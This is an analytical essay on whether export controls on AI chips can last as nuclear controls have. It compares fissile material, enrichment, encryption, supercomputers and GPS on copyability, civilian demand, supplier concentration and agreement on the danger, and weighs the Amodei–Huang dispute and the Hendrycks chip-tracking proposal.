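People on both sides of the argument over a compute cap cite nuclear controls, but they disagree about why those controls have lasted. Some point to the physical material and its few suppliers, others to its lack of civilian uses or the shared fear of nuclear war. The nuclear case alone cannot settle this, because all of these factors apply to fissile material to some degree. Enrichment, encryption and supercomputers are more informative cases, because each changed in some respects while under control and stayed the same in others.

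### The published explanations

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares how governments handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that physical things are much easier to control than knowledge or software, and that a control needs lasting agreement about the danger. Encryption gave officials little that was physical to control. In 1979 the NSA began discussing its worries openly with universities, and both sides accepted that some research deserved a security review. That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as companies came to need encryption and felt that officials were shutting them out.

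Sastry and colleagues focus more on why computing power is a good target for controls. They say it is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and comes from very few suppliers. They find nuclear controls encouraging because nuclear regulators also track a scarce input. But they point out that those controls developed over decades in response to crises and were not designed in advance.

Critics think AI lacks the features that made nuclear controls workable. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that governments can tell a peaceful nuclear programme from a military one, whereas the same AI system can help someone design a medicine or a nerve agent. They also note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel,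 which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get. On this view, AI has no such input, because smugglers already move large numbers of chips and Chinese companies may eventually make chips just as good.

The table compares the five cases on the features used in these explanations. The entries are rough judgements, and "then" marks a change while the controls were in place.

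| | Can others copy it? | Does the amount needed stay fixed? | Is it separate from ordinary goods? | Producers | Visibility | Civilian demand | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No | Yes | Yes | A few states | Medium | Small | Wide |
| Enrichment | Only by building a plant | No, plants shrank | Partly | More over time | High, then low | Moderate | Fairly wide |
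| Encryption | Yes, for free | One ordinary computer is enough | No | Hundreds | Very low | Small, then huge | Brief |
| Supercomputers | Only by building one | No, it tends to fall | Yes, then no | Few, then many | High, then low | Small, then large | Wide, then weak |
| AI chips | Only by making them | No, it falls fast | Mostly | A handful | High in bulk | Huge | Disputed |

### Why being physical is not enough

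Supercomputers are the clearest counterexample to the idea that physical controls last and software controls fail. Nobody copied a supercomputer the way people copied PGP, but the government had to keep raising its performance limits because the computer industry made the same level of performance common.

The end of the Cold War may also help explain why some controls ended, since it left the Western allies without a common enemy, and it probably sped up the changes of the 1990s. But the United States had already freed exports of early personal computers in 1985, when the Soviet Union was still its main adversary, so even strong agreement on the danger was not enough to keep a control on a common product in place.

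The rule also fails in the other direction, because governments can control some things that have no physical form. *Sovereign by necessity* gives the example of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. It could do this because it owned the satellites. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a similar basis, because users of the models, unlike users of PGP, did not have complete copies.

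Once people have copies of a program, an international agreement to restrict it does not help much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 decision to list "intrusion software" the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. That decision shows governments can agree to restrict a kind of program, but not that the restriction works. Encryption seems an equally close precedent and a discouraging one, since the Arrangement was restricting it in 1998, seven years after PGP came out.

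A control is still easier to maintain when the controlled item is physical, because a second bomb takes as much material as the first, whereas PGP could be copied for free. How much easier depends on how hard the item is to make and how many people already own something just as good.

### The gap between dangerous and ordinary uses

A test that fits the cases better is whether a dangerous use requires far more of the controlled item than people own for ordinary reasons. A control can last while that gap is wide. The controllability limit for supercomputers rests on similar reasoning, but the test applies to the other cases too.

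Fissile material has the widest gap between what the controlled use requires and what ordinary users have. A weapon takes kilograms of it, an amount that has hardly changed since 1945, and no shop, office or ordinary factory has any. An unexplained kilogram is therefore as alarming now as it was decades ago. Encryption never had a gap, because the same computer people used to write letters could also run PGP. Supercomputers had a wide gap, but it closed within about fifteen years, mainly because ordinary machines caught up.

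Enrichment is harder to classify. Centrifuges cut the electricity and space a plant needs, so supply controls became much weaker against a capable state. But no ordinary business needs a hall full of centrifuges, so inspectors or spies who find one know what it is, even if they still have to determine whether it is for fuel or weapons. If they found a room full of computers, they would have to work out what the computers were doing. This may be one reason enrichment controls have kept some value after the technology became easier, while the limits on mid-range computers lost nearly all of theirs.

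For AI chips, the gap between the computing needed and what ordinary chips provide depends on the task. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, chips of this kind made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule could cover them and leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Running a published model takes only a few chips, so the gap for that task is already small. The gap for training is also shrinking as algorithms need less compute and ordinary chips get faster.

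A precise measure does not by itself make a control last, although Sastry and colleagues count quantifiability among compute's four advantages. Limits on key lengths and supercomputer ratings used exact numbers and still failed. Plutonium accounts at a large reprocessing plant are much less exact, yet the controls on fissile material have mostly held. A good measure makes a rule easier to write and to enforce in court, but it does not stop the thing being measured from becoming common.

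### How much a small number of producers helps

Chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment if judged by the number of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas a single company makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) calls the American chip controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. This regime depends on a few other producers: Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

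Few foreign companies sold supercomputers comparable to American ones in the 1990s, but control was slipping anyway because so many American machines were already in use. Having few producers helps most when officials can also track each item after the sale. Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips into China, while all known seizures of weapon-usable nuclear material have been small. The two are not directly comparable, because seizures include only what police caught, but the critics are surely right that governments control access to chips much less reliably than access to plutonium.

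A monopoly also gives other countries a reason to end it. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that the possibility of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington. India built its Param computer for a similar reason. Controls that depend on a few suppliers therefore tend to undermine themselves by encouraging other countries to develop their own supply, though this can take a long time.

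AI Frontiers calls the present concentration of chipmaking temporary. That is very likely true, but "temporary" could mean five years or twenty-five. No other company had matched ASML's best machines by late 2026. A control can be useful if the alternatives are scarce or much worse, as Chinese developers' complaints about chip shortages suggest. The claim that AI has no input like enriched uranium is therefore too strong.

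Plans to build controls into chips depend on timing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the devices an international treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, are the least developed. He cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. He warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

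### Who bears the cost

Civilian demand best explains when governments gave up controls. Controls on encryption and supercomputers were fairly easy to keep while most buyers were governments, banks or laboratories, but came under heavy pressure once ordinary companies wanted the products. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should avoid controls that set national security against economic strength, since a strong economy is part of national security.

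Klyman and Piliero make a related argument about the line between civil and military uses of nuclear technology. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which a partner can run reactors on supplied fuel without enriching uranium itself. The partner gets the main civilian benefit without the most dangerous equipment. However, they exaggerate how sharp the line is. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built its large plant to recover plutonium for reactor fuel. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make uranium for weapons. Nuclear controls have survived some overlap between peaceful and military uses, partly because the overlap involves few plants.

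AI chips have by far the largest civilian market of the five cases, so on this explanation their export controls should already be in serious trouble. The controls have lasted since 2022, although the government has loosened them for the H200. One reason is that American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. Another may be that chips are scarce, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell in China. Netscape could make unlimited copies of its browser, so it could not make up for a lost foreign sale by selling that copy to someone else. If chips became plentiful, the controls would cost chipmakers more, and lobbying for looser rules would probably get stronger.

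Demand explains why Congress turned against the encryption controls in 1999, but not why a dissident could get PGP in 1991. A government can keep an ineffective control because it imposes little burden, or give up an effective one because the burden is too great.

### Whether agreement on the danger has its own effect

People more readily agree that something is dangerous when the controls are little burden to them. The consensus on encryption faded just as companies began to make money from it, so rising demand may have partly caused the loss of agreement. This makes it hard to test Vermeer's view that consensus keeps a control in place.

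His best evidence comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s leading scientists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous microbes, and they called for a pause in some experiments. University and company laboratories observed the pause, though many could have carried on. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, which included a Soviet delegation, agreed that the work could resume under safety rules. Agreement among the researchers was enough, without any government rationing a scarce input, at least for a short pause in a small field with a fairly narrow technical question.

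In 2018, shared norms failed to stop a Chinese scientist from creating the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his country's regulations and ignored public warnings from other scientists, and some researchers had known about his work and did not intervene. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Shared norms can restrain most of a profession, which is useful when the danger needs a large team, but they protect much less well against a danger that one determined person can create.

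Nuclear agreement was also narrower than it looks. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. A study discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to the study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The treaty let them keep their own weapons, but they accepted limits on themselves in other agreements, such as the 1963 test ban and the later START treaty. An AI treaty that restrained the leading countries would be more like those agreements.

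At least only a few governments would have to agree. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

### Are chips like nuclear weapons?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that it was crazy to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. According to TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea*, he compared it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He argued that AI models are essentially intelligence, and asked people to imagine one country controlling 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner.

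Speaking at Stanford, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the comparison of GPUs to nuclear weapons stupid. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). His reply answers the slogan well but the policy poorly, because most of those billion people own gaming cards, which the export rules largely exempt. A reader commenting on the article suggested that one GPU is more like 0.001% of a bomb factory, which would make a whole factory equivalent to 100,000 GPUs, about the size of a large AI cluster.

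Huang made a better argument in April 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a milder version of the comparison to him. Patel suggested that computing power is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which countries still do not sell freely. Huang answered that Nvidia sells a chip, "and it's a chip that they can make themselves." He said that China has plenty of energy, so it can use more of its own slower chips, and that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms anyway.

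Patel replied that China could not yet make enough chips, citing estimates that it could produce about a tenth of the computing power available to the United States. He also argued that the amount of computing power still matters after training, since a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang conceded that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. This weakens his case, since withholding better chips puts China at some disadvantage. But he is right that China can partly replace them, whereas a country without enriched uranium cannot use a less effective kind of uranium instead.

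Both men have money at stake. Huang wants to sell chips in China, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more careful case, comparing chips to nuclear material rather than nuclear weapons. They propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would make inspection visits, use cameras to confirm that the chips were still in place, and verify that supposedly broken chips were out of use.

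The proposed AI chip controls mainly target terrorists and small pariah states. They would encourage China to guard its own chips, much as the United States paid to secure Russian uranium after 1991, because neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group gets the chips. This resembles the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which rivals cooperated against third parties, so it has a better precedent than a plan to keep chips from China.

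Chips would be easier to guard than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can build controls into them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off if someone moved it to the wrong country. But Sastry and colleagues note that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they might detect uranium.

The comparison between compute and fissile material is weakest on quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues write that compute determines what an AI can do much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and they cite a correlation above 95% between a model's training compute and its test scores. This is good evidence that larger training runs produce better models, but not that a given capability will always need the same compute. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed in the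 past. A terrorist group also doesn't need to train a dangerous model if it can download one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to protect their model weights as well. Without that protection, tracking chips would do little against the small groups they worry about most.

The most common objection to the comparison is that chips have many uses. Uranium has two main ones, bombs and electricity, and a government can monitor a power station without monitoring the households that use its electricity. A data centre's customers decide what its chips do, so a regulator who wants to permit drug research but forbid a certain kind of training has to learn something about each customer's work, which threatens privacy and trade secrets. This is a serious objection to rules about how people use chips, but a weaker one to rules about who may buy them in large numbers, because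 those can work without anyone reading the customers' code.

Both critical articles recommend regulating behaviour instead. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but think it will be nearly impossible to stop those models from spreading afterwards. They suggest agreements like the 2015 one in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal intellectual property through hacking. The AI Frontiers article favours standards bodies like those for aviation. Such rules do not depend on scarcity, so better algorithms would not weaken them. But they work on governments and companies that care about their reputation or fear a penalty, and would hardly restrain a terrorist.

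AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even a crude one transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This difference partly supports chip controls, although the article uses it to argue for dropping the nuclear model. A single leak of a few kilograms of material can defeat nuclear controls if a crude bomb is enough, whereas leaky chip controls can still keep a rival behind if more and better chips always help. This reasoning does not apply to abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing a pathogen.

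### What these comparisons can establish

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Some borrowed concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others looked for mistakes to avoid, or cited the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments could consider equally bold ones now. Hatz argues that differences alone do not make the comparison worthless, because it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

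That is a sensible defence, but her choice of studies favours it. She included only works that discussed a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so she would have excluded an article that only argued against the comparison. Her review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of whether they should.

The researchers she reviews also warn that their own evidence is limited. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built a bomb. Adding encryption, enrichment and supercomputers helps, but five cases with seven features each still fit many explanations. The supercomputer case is enough to refute the general rule that physical controls last, but showing which feature matters most would take much more evidence. There is also no historical formula for predicting how many years a control will hold.

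Hatz also notes that the comparisons have changed. Early studies looked at the 1940s, when scientists were still debating whether to keep fission research secret, while recent ones look more at treaties, inspections and regulation. She suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Supercomputers show how this can happen, since a description that was accurate in 1984 would have been wrong about most of their important features by 1999.
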